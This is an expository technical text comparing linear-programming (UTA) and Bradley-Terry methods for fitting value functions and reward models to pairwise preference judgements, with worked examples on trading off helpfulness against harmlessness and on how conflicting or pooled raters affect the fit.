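If the analyst keeps the three judgements but removes the breakpoints at level 2, both curves become straight lines and B has a value of exactly 0.5. B then beats A by 0.05 only if v(3) is at most 0.45, and beats C by 0.05 only if u(3) is at most 0.45. The two weights, u(3) and v(3), add up to 1, so together they exceed these limits by at least 0.10, which is the minimum total slack. If the slack is on responses instead of judgements, the minimum is 0.075, because raising B's value helps satisfy both judgements. Restoring the breakpoints reduces the minimum slack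 to zero.

Adding breakpoints, one of three moves that Greco and colleagues list, can reduce slack only until every level in the data has its own breakpoint. Any slack that remains must have another cause, such as a gap ε that is too large, a rater's mistake, an unscored attribute, or preferences that no additive function fits.

Another option is to revise the judgements. Greco and colleagues give a program with yes-or-no variables that finds the smallest set of judgements whose removal lets the rest fit. Such programs are much harder to solve than linear ones when there are many judgements. They can also remove a judgement that the rater meant. In the straight-line example, the only single judgement whose removal helps is the preference for B over A, which the rater did mean. The misfit comes from the straight lines. An analyst should therefore try more breakpoints before asking a rater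 to reconsider.

Revision can be extensive, as in Siskos's study of a French furniture maker that wanted to pick 150 of its 666 outlets for a new product line. After a first fit to the commercial director's ranking, the managing director dropped one attribute, split another in two and gave a new ranking of 50 shops. The new function still recovered only 68% of the information in that ranking by Siskos's measure, on which a random order would score 50%.

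The analyst's last option is to accept the misfit and work with all the functions whose total slack stays within a limit slightly above the minimum. UTA-GMS can compute necessary and possible rankings from these functions, though the rankings will contradict or leave open some of the rater's own judgements. Developers with thousands of judgements from many people will nearly always end up taking this option, since some of the judgements will conflict and the developers can't go back to each rater.

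### Hinge loss and OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

Machine learning researchers use the same penalty under another name. For a given value function, the smallest slack that satisfies a judgement is

max(0, ε − [U(a) − U(b)]).

The slack for each comparison is a hinge loss. It is zero when the preferred response scores at least ε higher than the other, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Minimising total slack therefore minimises total hinge loss.

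Conversely, minimising total hinge loss with a gap of 1 can be written as a linear program for any score that is a weighted sum of features, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …. The analyst gives each judgement a variable σ that must be at least 0 and at least 1 minus the preferred response's lead, then minimises the sum of the σ values. Every condition is linear in the weights, and at the minimum each σ equals the hinge loss for its judgement. This program does not include UTA's conditions on the curves.

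OpenAI fitted part of a safety reward in this way in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, and added a weighted sum of features to its score:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … .

Most features were the probability an AI rater gave that a simple statement about the response was true, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". There were 20 features for requests the model should refuse outright, 23 for requests it should refuse more gently, such as those about self-harm, and 18 for requests it should answer.

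The comparisons came from ranking responses by written rules. For each of about 6,700 requests, a language model produced four responses of different quality, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with forbidden content. People labelled only 518 responses, and the researchers used those labels to improve the AI rater's instructions. The fitted weights therefore reflect OpenAI's policy and are little evidence of which trade-offs users would make.

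Mu and colleagues minimised the hinge loss by gradient descent, which took a couple of minutes on a laptop. Their problem would have been a linear program if they had not also penalised large weights. About 300 requests per category were enough for a low error rate, as expected with so few weights.

The researchers then trained language models with different rewards, and members of their team judged the responses without knowing which model had written each one.

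| Training data or reward | Responses without forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety judgements added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule Based Rewards avoided most of the excessive refusals that came with human safety data. The advantage over training on helpfulness alone is less certain. In the human evaluation, the combined score for safety and willingness to answer was 97.1 with Rule Based Rewards and 95.8 with helpfulness training alone, a difference not much larger than its margin of error. Only 70 of the 353 requests in that evaluation should have been refused. An automated evaluation on more requests showed a clearer gain, from 92.1 to 94.4.

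These results don't show that a weighted sum is better than a reward model that reads the text. The two safety methods used different data. The first version of the human data contained so few examples of bad refusals that the resulting model refused every acceptable request in the evaluation, and the researchers had to correct the data before making the comparison. Rule Based Rewards also relied on a text-based reward model for helpfulness.

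The experiments show that the weights directly control the trade-off. On a smaller model with fitted weights, 94.5% of responses were safe and 93.7% of acceptable requests were not refused. With large weights set by hand, the figures were 98.6% and 87.7%. Because the helpfulness score has a fixed scale, larger safety weights make the model give up more helpfulness to avoid a violation.

The reward was also less additive than its linear formula suggests, because five of the features already contained interactions. These features were probabilities that a response belonged to a class such as "ideal" or "disallowed", and Mu and colleagues computed them by multiplying the probabilities that several statements about the response were true. A polite apology could therefore count for more in a response with no forbidden content than in one with some.

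## Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, and what it shows of the trade-off

Developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model by adjusting it until the responses raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. The penalty for ranking a pair wrongly resembles the hinge loss, but it comes from a model of how often raters choose each response, so the scores can also reflect how strong a preference is.

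### From text to one score

Developers usually start from a language model that can already predict text. They remove the layer that outputs predictions of the next word and add one that outputs a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, explain. The rest of the network turns a request x and a response y into a list of features φ₁, φ₂, …, with 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model and 8,192 in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The new layer adds them up with weights:

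r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … .

Training adjusts the weights and usually the features too.

Bradley and Terry's original method has no features and estimates a separate score for each item. This works when every item takes part in many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of a public contest between 130 language models, which each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward-model data, a response typically appears in only one comparison. Because similar responses have similar features, the network can still learn from such data and can score responses that no rater has seen.

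### The loss for one pair

The model turns two scores into a probability. If a and b are responses to the same request x, the probability that a rater prefers a is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

Sun and colleagues show that this formula assumes each rater sees a response's true score plus a personal error. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's errors on the two responses being compared follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve.

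The loss for one judgement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores the partial answer B at 1.2 and the refusal A at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives B a 69% chance of being preferred. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater prefers B and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the rater prefers A.

| Lead of the preferred response | Predicted chance of that choice | Logistic loss | Hinge loss with a required gap of 1 |
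|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0 |

Training computes the average loss on a small batch of judgements, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. Each judgement pushes the pair's two scores apart in proportion to 1 − P, which is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 0.8 and 0.02 when it leads by 4. Judgements that the model already predicts well therefore have little further influence.

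Unlike the hinge loss, the logistic loss never reaches zero. If raters prefer B to A, B to C and A to C and never contradict themselves, widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss, so there is no best set of scores. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the classical condition for a unique set of scores, apart from a constant added to all of them, is that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Large datasets contain contradictions, which limit the gaps. Developers also limit them by stopping training early. Bai and colleagues, for example, typically went through their data only once.

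### What the judgements determine

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to the question about car theft would therefore leave the model's predicted judgements unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this for any constant that depends only on the request. A refusal that scores 2 on the car question therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on a question about poisons. This doesn't affect trade-off rates, because they compare responses to a single request.

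The unit of the scores depends on how random the judgements are. A gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning. If raters become more careless but keep the same priorities, they choose the better response less often and the fitted gaps shrink. Take the rater from the earlier example, who values A at 0.55, B at 0.70 and C at 0.45, and divide the differences by a noise level:

| Pair | Difference in value | Choice frequency at noise 0.1 | Choice frequency at noise 0.2 |
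|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.15 | 82% | 68% |
| A over C | 0.10 | 73% | 62% |
| B over C | 0.25 | 92% | 78% |

The fitted gap between B and A is 1.5 at the lower noise level and 0.75 at the higher one. At both levels, it is one and a half times the gap between A and C. Changing the noise level doesn't change the ratios of gaps, and a trade-off rate is such a ratio. So with enough repeated judgements, a logistic fit could recover strengths of preference that UTA can learn only from direct questions about them.

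That requires the same noise on every pair. Raters may notice a missing answer at once but overlook a risky detail unless they read closely. The harmlessness gaps would then shrink more than the helpfulness gaps, and the raters would look more tolerant of risk than they are. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters whose attention varies from pair to pair and finds that the fitted scores can even reverse the order the raters would choose after careful thought.

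### When no scores fit the judgements

Bradley-Terry scores imply that odds multiply. If B beats A at odds of 4 to 1 and A beats C at 2 to 1, then B must beat C at 8 to 1 under the model. Raters may prefer B to C at only 3 to 1, in which case no scores match all three frequencies.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out when scores exist and what training finds when they don't. They start from data in which each request has a winning and a losing response, without assuming that raters have scores in mind. Scores exist exactly when we can assign every response a positive number so that, in each compared pair, the odds of one response beating the other equal its number divided by the other's.

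The Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed to hold if the winner and loser are drawn independently for each request, as when a developer takes winners from a good language model and losers from a bad one. The fitted score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the response's frequency among winners and its frequency among losers. This score captures how the two sources differ, which may not match anyone's view of how to balance help against harm. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit badly when the winner is an edited version of the loser.

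If no scores fit exactly, training approaches the closest Bradley-Terry model in the Kullback-Leibler sense. For a pair in which raters choose a with frequency p and the model predicts q, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as the prediction gets worse. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average loss equals a constant plus the average of these divergences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A pair judged a thousand times therefore counts a thousand times as much as a pair judged once, and pairs that nobody compared don't count.

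Which pairs raters compare can determine whether the model scores a refusal above a full answer. Suppose raters prefer B to A 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 55% of the time. They favour A over C directly, but they choose C over B more often (40%) than A over B (30%). In the table, the judgements that don't compare A with C are split evenly between the other two pairs.

| Share of judgements that compare A with C | Fitted chance that A beats C |
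|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. A developer who mostly compared partial answers with either refusals or full answers would get a model that scores the full answer above the refusal, although most raters prefer the refusal.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on 16 artificial items. They changed the choice frequencies so that no scores could match them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry scores the same. With 131,072 judgements, training came close to those scores on both the original and the altered data. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the original data and 6.6 on the altered data. More judgements would not remove most of the error on the altered data.

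They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Models trained on Bai and colleagues' data (HH-RLHF) and on *PKU-SafeRLHF* were about 74% and 75% accurate, compared with 82% for a model trained on UltraFeedback itself. The two safety datasets contained fewer of the comparisons that mattered for the test. The correct answers came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

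### A single score need not be additive

A reward model's last step is a weighted sum, but the model need not have the same limits as UTA, because the terms are learned features of the whole text. For example, one feature could be high only when a response is both detailed and dangerous. A negative weight on that feature would make extra detail lower the score of dangerous responses but not of safe ones.

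The grid's nine responses form 36 pairs, each of which could have its own choice frequency. Bradley-Terry scores reduce these frequencies to eight free numbers, because n items have n − 1 independent score differences (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). An additive score on the same grid has only four free numbers, two for the steps in helpfulness and two for the steps in harmlessness. The other four numbers in the Bradley-Terry scores can describe interactions between helpfulness and harmlessness.

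A reward model's features don't have to correspond to helpfulness or harmlessness, so their weights don't show the trade-off rate between the two, except in reward models built with named components.

### Estimating a trade-off rate from outside

An analyst can still probe a reward model by scoring versions of a response that differ in one attribute at a time. Suppose a model gives these scores to four answers to the car question:

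| | Partial answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slight risk | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Some risk | 1.2 | 1.0 |

From the partial answer with slight risk, one more level of helpfulness raises the score by 0.4, and one less level of harmlessness lowers it by 0.8. The trade-off rate there is 0.4/0.8, so one level of helpfulness makes up for about half a level of harmlessness. Any constant for the request cancels out, and so does the unit of the scores.

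The same four scores show that the model is not additive. If it were, a full answer would also add 0.4 when there is some risk, but here it lowers the score by 0.2. No additive function of the two attributes can rank the four answers this way. A gain that only shrank from 0.4 to 0.3 would be weaker evidence, because a sum can sometimes give the same ranking as a function that isn't additive. For example, log h + log s ranks answers in the same order as h × s.

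It is hard to get versions that differ in only one attribute. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite responses to change a single attribute and found that it also changed others. In one example, a film review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the score, but the score rose to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

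Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, returning the chosen quality to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. In the example, both rewrites have correct spelling and score −5.6. In a larger test, the researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The estimate from two rewrites correctly stayed near zero, while the estimates from one rewrite and from a simple comparison of averages became more wrong as the number of typos grew.

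The correction also matters for real reward models, where simple averages gave much larger estimates of the effects of length and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suspect that much of the "length bias" reported for reward models comes from how people measured it.

Reber and colleagues' proof that double rewriting works assumes that accidental changes, such as corrected typos, add a separate amount to the score and don't interact with the quality under study. The method can therefore detect an interaction between helpfulness and harmlessness only if the rewriting errors don't interact with either. It also treats each quality as present or absent and averages over many responses. They found that the average effect can depend strongly on whether the original responses already had the quality, so one average would be a poor substitute for a trade-off rate at a given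 response.

It may be impossible to rewrite some responses to be more helpful without also making them more harmful. A fuller explanation of how thieves open a car is more useful because it contains more practical detail, but that detail also makes it riskier. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instructs a language model to improve one attribute while "strictly preserving" everything else, but no instruction can separate two attributes that depend on the same sentences.

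Rewritten responses may also be unlike anything in the training data. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models only on responses written by language models, then tested them on two human-written answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance, and the other gave a detailed account with subtle errors. The reward models scored the second much higher. A trade-off rate computed from responses unlike the training data would describe the model correctly but give little information about the raters it learned from.

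### Why a model may not learn the trade-off

A network that can represent a trade-off still has to learn it from the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a reward model cannot distinguish between responses with the same feature values, whatever the raters prefer. The model can also learn to reward the wrong features. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most winning responses in a dataset are detailed and polite, the model may reward detail and politeness everywhere.

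In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied what happens when one model has to learn both goals. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from six small language models of the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained each of the six on helpfulness judgements, on harmlessness judgements and on both, with three runs for each version. They then tested the reward models on public benchmarks in which one response is known to be better.

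One of these benchmarks, XSTest, includes both requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that contain alarming words. The table shows how often the reward models preferred the right response.

| Training data | Requests to refuse | Harmless requests to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The models trained on one goal mostly learned to prefer either answers or refusals, whatever the request. The models trained on both goals distinguished the two kinds of request to some extent. But on a different set, made up of dangerous requests, they preferred the refusal only 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for models trained on harmlessness alone.

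Models trained only on harmlessness did better than the others on several tests in which the worse response looks more helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign of robustness. But the same models scored the worse response higher in more than 80% of pairs on an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, so they may simply give lower scores to responses that look helpful.

To measure what joint training loses, the researchers took the test items that at least one of the two single-goal models got right and calculated the share that the joint model also got right. This share, which they call retention, was 0.567 on helpfulness tests and 0.623 on harmlessness tests. Retention probably overstates the loss. When the two single-goal models disagree about a pair, one of them has to be right, even if it always prefers answers or always prefers refusals. Together they can therefore cover almost every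 item without either having learned the trade-off, and no single model could be expected to match that.

Accuracy on new HH-RLHF pairs is a fairer comparison. For the SmolLM2 models, the loss from joint training shrinks with size:

| Parameters | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

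The GPT-2 models show no such steady trend, but Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern over a much wider range of model sizes. When they gave harmlessness judgements ten times as much weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The largest model that Tanwar and Atanasova trained had 1.7 billion parameters, so their results may exaggerate the conflict in the reward models that leading developers use.

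Even where the joint models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-goal models. The level of a score has no meaning in a Bradley-Terry model, but smaller gaps between responses mean less confident predictions. Bai and colleagues also found their jointly trained models slightly underconfident. The trade-off rates stay the same if all gaps shrink by the same factor, but nobody has shown that the gaps shrink this way.

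Tanwar and Atanasova looked for a cause inside the networks by identifying the neurons most active on each kind of data. The helpful and harmless models shared about 50% of these neurons, compared with 30% for random choices. Switching off the shared neurons in the joint models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

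They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-goal model into the joint one. On harmlessness tests, activity from the two single-goal models tended to push accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas copying random neurons gave 0.375. On helpfulness tests the score was −0.04, too close to zero to show much. The shared neurons seem to be one place where the goals interfere, at least in small models. This interference is different from an interaction in the raters' preferences. Either may cause a reward model to depart from additivity.

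A larger network cannot make up for missing judgements. HH-RLHF collects its two kinds of judgement in separate conversations, so its raters almost never weigh help against harm. Bai and colleagues suggest that their models may first classify the conversation as one kind or the other and then score the response accordingly. A model can predict both sets of judgements this way, but its score for a borderline request like the car question then depends on how the network happens to generalise. Raters who give overall judgements, as in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, have to settle the conflict between help and harm themselves.

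## How the two methods treat conflicting judgements

Raters often disagree about the same pair, and the fitting rule determines how their disagreements affect the value function. Fitting an additive function to the same judgements by linear programming and then by logistic likelihood isolates the effect of the fitting rule.

### One pair, a hundred judgements

Suppose 100 raters compare the refusal A (1,3) with the full answer C (3,1), and k of them prefer A. Write g for the gap U(A) − U(C). In the linear program, each judgement for A needs a slack of max(0, ε − g) and each judgement for C needs max(0, ε + g). While g is between −ε and ε, the total slack is

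k(ε − g) + (100 − k)(ε + g) = 100ε − (2k − 100)g.

If k is above 50, the total slack falls as g grows towards ε, so the program widens the gap to ε. Beyond ε, the judgements for A need no slack, but those for C need more as the gap grows, so the total rises. The best gap is therefore ε for any majority short of unanimity.

Logistic likelihood minimises −k ln P − (100 − k) ln(1 − P), where P = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A. The minimum is at P = k/100, which gives

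g = ln(k/(100 − k)).

| Judgements for A | Gap from linear programming | Minimum total slack | Gap from Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | ε | 90ε | 0.20 |
| 70 of 100 | ε | 60ε | 0.85 |
| 95 of 100 | ε | 10ε | 2.94 |

Linear programming thus discards the strength of preference in the frequencies. The total slack reflects how much raters disagree, but the fitted curves don't. The size of a majority affects the curves only when several pairs favour different curves, and it then sets each pair's weight: a 95–5 split has a net weight of 90, and a 55–45 split a net weight of 10. The program is also unstable near an even split. If four raters switch from A, turning a 52–48 majority into a 48–52 minority, the gap jumps from ε to −ε, while the Bradley-Terry gap moves only from 0.08 to −0.08.

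The lost information affects the trade-off rate. Suppose the raters also compare A with a response at (1,1), which refuses the request but carries some risk, and 98 of 100 prefer A. The two responses differ only in harmlessness, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives v(3) = ln(98/2) = 3.89. Subtracting the gap between A and C from v(3) gives u(3). On average over the scale, one level of helpfulness is worth 0.95 levels of harmlessness if 55 raters prefer A to C, 0.78 if 70 do and 0.24 if 95 do. With ε = 0.05, the linear program gives 0.90 in all three cases.

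The Bradley-Terry figures are right only if raters are equally error-prone on both pairs and the developer keeps the vote frequencies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Splits of 55–45 and 95–5 then both become a single win for A, so the Bradley-Terry model gets no more information than the linear program.

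### When nobody disagrees

Unanimous judgements cause the opposite problem. If all 100 raters prefer A to C, the logistic loss of 100 ln(1 + e^(−g)) keeps falling as the score gap g widens, from 0.67 at a gap of 5 to 0.0045 at a gap of 10. According to *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023), the score of any item that has won at least once and never lost grows without limit.

This would happen constantly if every AI response had its own free score, since most responses appear in only one comparison. It is less likely when scores are built from shared attributes or learned features, because a judgement about one response also constrains the scores of others.

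The usual remedy is to penalize large scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, which guarantees a single best set of scores. But the gap between two scores then depends on λ as well as on the raters' judgements. When all raters prefer A to C, the gap is 2.1 at λ = 0.1, 3.9 at λ = 0.01 and 5.8 at λ = 0.001.

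Values in the linear program can't grow without limit because they are confined to a scale from 0 to 1, though judgements that don't conflict still allow a wide range of weights. The two rules can even lead to the same function. Suppose every rater prefers B to A, B to C and A to C, and an analyst fits the additive Bradley-Terry model with u(3) + v(3) fixed at a large total. The smallest gaps then account for nearly all of the loss. The best fit, once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, therefore approaches the function that Beuthe and Scannella's rule selects, which has the largest possible smallest gap.

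Raters' errors can therefore be useful, because raters err more often when the gap between two options is narrow, so the error rate indicates the gap's size. Error-free judgements show only which option is better. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies this for weighted sums of features, which include UTA's functions if each step between breakpoints counts as a feature. When raters never err and the analyst doesn't choose the pairs, a moderate number of judgements is enough to predict new ones, but for many kinds of data no method can recover the weights efficiently. If raters err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the weights can be estimated, provided that the pairs differ enough on every feature. An analyst who can choose each pair can recover the weights whether or not raters err.

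### Learning rewards without a model of errors

The case for linear programming is that people may not err in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) develops a method that makes no such assumption. Its raters compare trajectories, or sequences of situations and actions, such as a robot's moves. Every action in every situation has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, and a trajectory's value is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. This value is also additive, but over steps instead of attributes.

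The method keeps a whole solution set of reward functions. A function r belongs to the set if every comparison satisfies

r(rejected trajectory) − r(chosen trajectory) ≤ εᵣ.

All comparisons share the same slack εᵣ. A negative εᵣ means that the chosen trajectory must lead by a minimum amount.

Sharing the slack makes the method more sensitive to conflict than UTA. If 99 raters prefer A to C and one prefers C to A, the set contains only functions that score A and C within εᵣ of each other. A 50–50 split gives the same set, so the method doesn't capture which option most raters preferred. Kim and colleagues recognise that conflicting judgements can lead to useless solutions, such as a reward of zero everywhere. They suggest starting with a large εᵣ and lowering it until the set becomes trivial or empty.

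They also give a guarantee for new comparisons. With N comparisons, the chance that a function in the set violates the inequality on a new one is at most

√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the limit is 3.9%. However, the proof treats the reward function as if someone had fixed it before collecting the data. A function chosen to fit the data needs a looser limit that depends on how many rewards are free to vary. For example, if a million responses each have their own reward, a function can satisfy all 1,000 comparisons and do no better than chance on new ones.

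Kim and colleagues' example of a Bradley-Terry failure has three options, which can stand for the three answers to the car question. The rater always prefers B to A and A to C. The data contain far more comparisons of A with C than of B with A, and none of B with C. The scores must sum to zero, and their squares to at most 1. Under this cap, widening the gap on the common pair reduces the loss most, so the model scores A above B. The published proof requires the common pair to be about 40 times as frequent as the rare one, but an exact solution of the example shows that 4.4 times is enough. A more cautious version of the Bradley-Terry method, which marks down rarely compared options, also picks A. The linear program ranks B first as long as it requires a small lead, because widening a gap beyond that lead does not improve its objective.

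The cap causes the mistake. Without it, the Bradley-Terry scores would grow without limit but in the right order. Stopping training early may cause a similar mistake. If free scores start at zero, the first training step puts A above B whenever the A–C comparisons are more than twice as common as the B–A ones.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation with 10 states and 2 actions. One action was worth 1.0 and the other 0.9 in every state, and each trajectory had 20 steps. They repeated the test 200 times for each number of comparisons and measured how far the best behaviour under the learned rewards differed from the truly best behaviour. The linear program's error fell quickly as comparisons were added, while the cautious Bradley-Terry method's error fell slowly.

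The simulated rater always chose the trajectory with the higher true value, which favours the linear program. When choices contain no errors, Bradley-Terry scores have no finite best value, and the linear program can use a negative εᵣ, which Kim and colleagues set to −0.01. With thousands of judgements from people who sometimes err, probably no reward function would satisfy the constraints if εᵣ were negative. The linear program's advantage in the simulation is therefore evidence only about judgements that don't conflict.

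### An additive function with Bradley-Terry errors

An analyst can keep UTA's readable curves and still learn from frequencies by fitting an additive function with a logistic likelihood. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* does this for one person at a time. The method first treats all piecewise-linear additive functions on a given set of breakpoints as equally likely, then gives more probability to those under which the Bradley-Terry model makes the person's choices more likely. The analyst can use the resulting probability distribution over functions to report how likely it is that A is better than C.

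The published method limits how certain a predicted choice can be, which is a drawback for data with many repeated judgements. Values run from 0 to 1 and enter the Bradley-Terry formula directly, so the gap between two options' values can't exceed 1, and the predicted probability of a choice can't exceed e/(1 + e), or 73%. If a rater chooses A over C 95 times in 100, the most probable function has the largest possible gap, with v(3) = 1 and u(3) = 0, which would make a careful rater look like one who doesn't value helpfulness at all. Dividing the gap by an adjustable noise level τ removes the limit. At τ = 0.1, a 95% majority corresponds to a gap of 0.29. The analyst would have to estimate τ from the person's other choices. The limit matters less with the handful of judgements that decision analysts usually collect.

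Response times provide information about strength of preference even when a person judges each pair only once. The method assumes that people decide faster when the gap is wider. In one version, the average time is

e^(−c₁|g| − c₂),

where c₁ describes how strongly the gap affects a person's speed and c₂ reflects their general pace. Both are estimated along with the curves. In an experiment, 30 people chose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Functions fitted with response times and viewing times matched their preferences better than functions fitted to choices alone.

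*Attention Limited Reward Learning* measures how much information response times add to choices, using a task in which the true difference between the options is known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

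Comparing AI responses takes a lot of reading, so a slow judgement may only mean that the answers were long. *ResponseRank* reduces this problem by comparing response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those from one rater. In tests on artificial data with simulated response times, it matched the performance of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% of the judgements. Its language-model experiment used agreement between raters instead of response times.

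### Three additive raters, one cycle

So far, conflict has meant that some judgements go against the majority on a pair. Raters can also disagree in a way that leaves no consistent majority ranking, even if each of them has an additive value function. Consider three raters with these marginal values at levels 1, 2 and 3:

| Rater | u | v | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0, 0.10, 0.20 | 0, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
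| Pragmatic | 0, 0.50, 0.60 | 0, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All-or-nothing | 0, 0.10, 0.60 | 0, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The cautious rater ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, where ≻ means "is better than". The pragmatic rater, who is nearly satisfied with a partial answer, ranks B ≻ C ≻ A. The all-or-nothing rater, who thinks a partial answer is of little use and a slight risk is not much better than a larger one, ranks C ≻ A ≻ B.

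Suppose two of three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no value function, additive or not, can reproduce them. A poor fit to pooled judgements is therefore not evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness interact in any single rater's preferences.

The Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C the same score. Each response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so raising or lowering its score cannot improve the fit. The model predicts an even split on every pair, as it would if the raters had chosen at random.

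In the linear program, each pair has two judgements one way and one the other. If all gaps are at most ε, the slack for A and B is 3ε − [U(A) − U(B)], and the other two pairs have the same form. Going round the cycle, the three gaps cancel:

[U(A) − U(B)] + [U(B) − U(C)] + [U(C) − U(A)] = 0.

The total is therefore 9ε for every function that ties the three responses or ranks them in any order with gaps up to ε, and it is higher if any gap exceeds ε. The software will still return one of these functions, and an analyst who doesn't check for alternatives could mistake its arbitrary ranking for the raters' view.

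### Pooled raters and Borda counts

Even without a cycle, pooling raters' judgements can produce a ranking that most raters reject. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to pooled judgements rank responses by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a response to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. The proof assumes that every response has its own score and that all pairs appear equally often.

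Halpern and colleagues give a short argument that a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. At the best fit, no small change in a response's score can lower the loss. This requires the response's predicted chance of winning, averaged over its rivals, to equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. They trace this identity to Zermelo. The predicted average rises with the score, so a higher Borda count requires a higher score.

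Suppose 60 raters share the cautious rater's values and 40 share the pragmatic rater's. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. The Borda counts are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so the Bradley-Terry model scores B, the partial answer, highest, although a majority prefers A, the refusal, to either alternative. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda counts favour responses that are broadly acceptable over those that a narrower majority likes best. That may be what a developer wants from an assistant with many kinds of users, but it isn't obvious from the loss function.

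Linear programming instead ties A and B and puts both ε above C. Raising A above B by a small amount δ would reduce the slack on the A–B judgements by 20δ, but it would also widen A's lead over C beyond ε, which adds 40δ of slack because 40 raters prefer C to A.

Borda counts also depend on which responses are in the data. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. If the data contained three near-copies of B, and raters split evenly between the copies, B's Borda count would fall from 70% to 58% and the refusal would have the highest score, even though no rater's preferences had changed.

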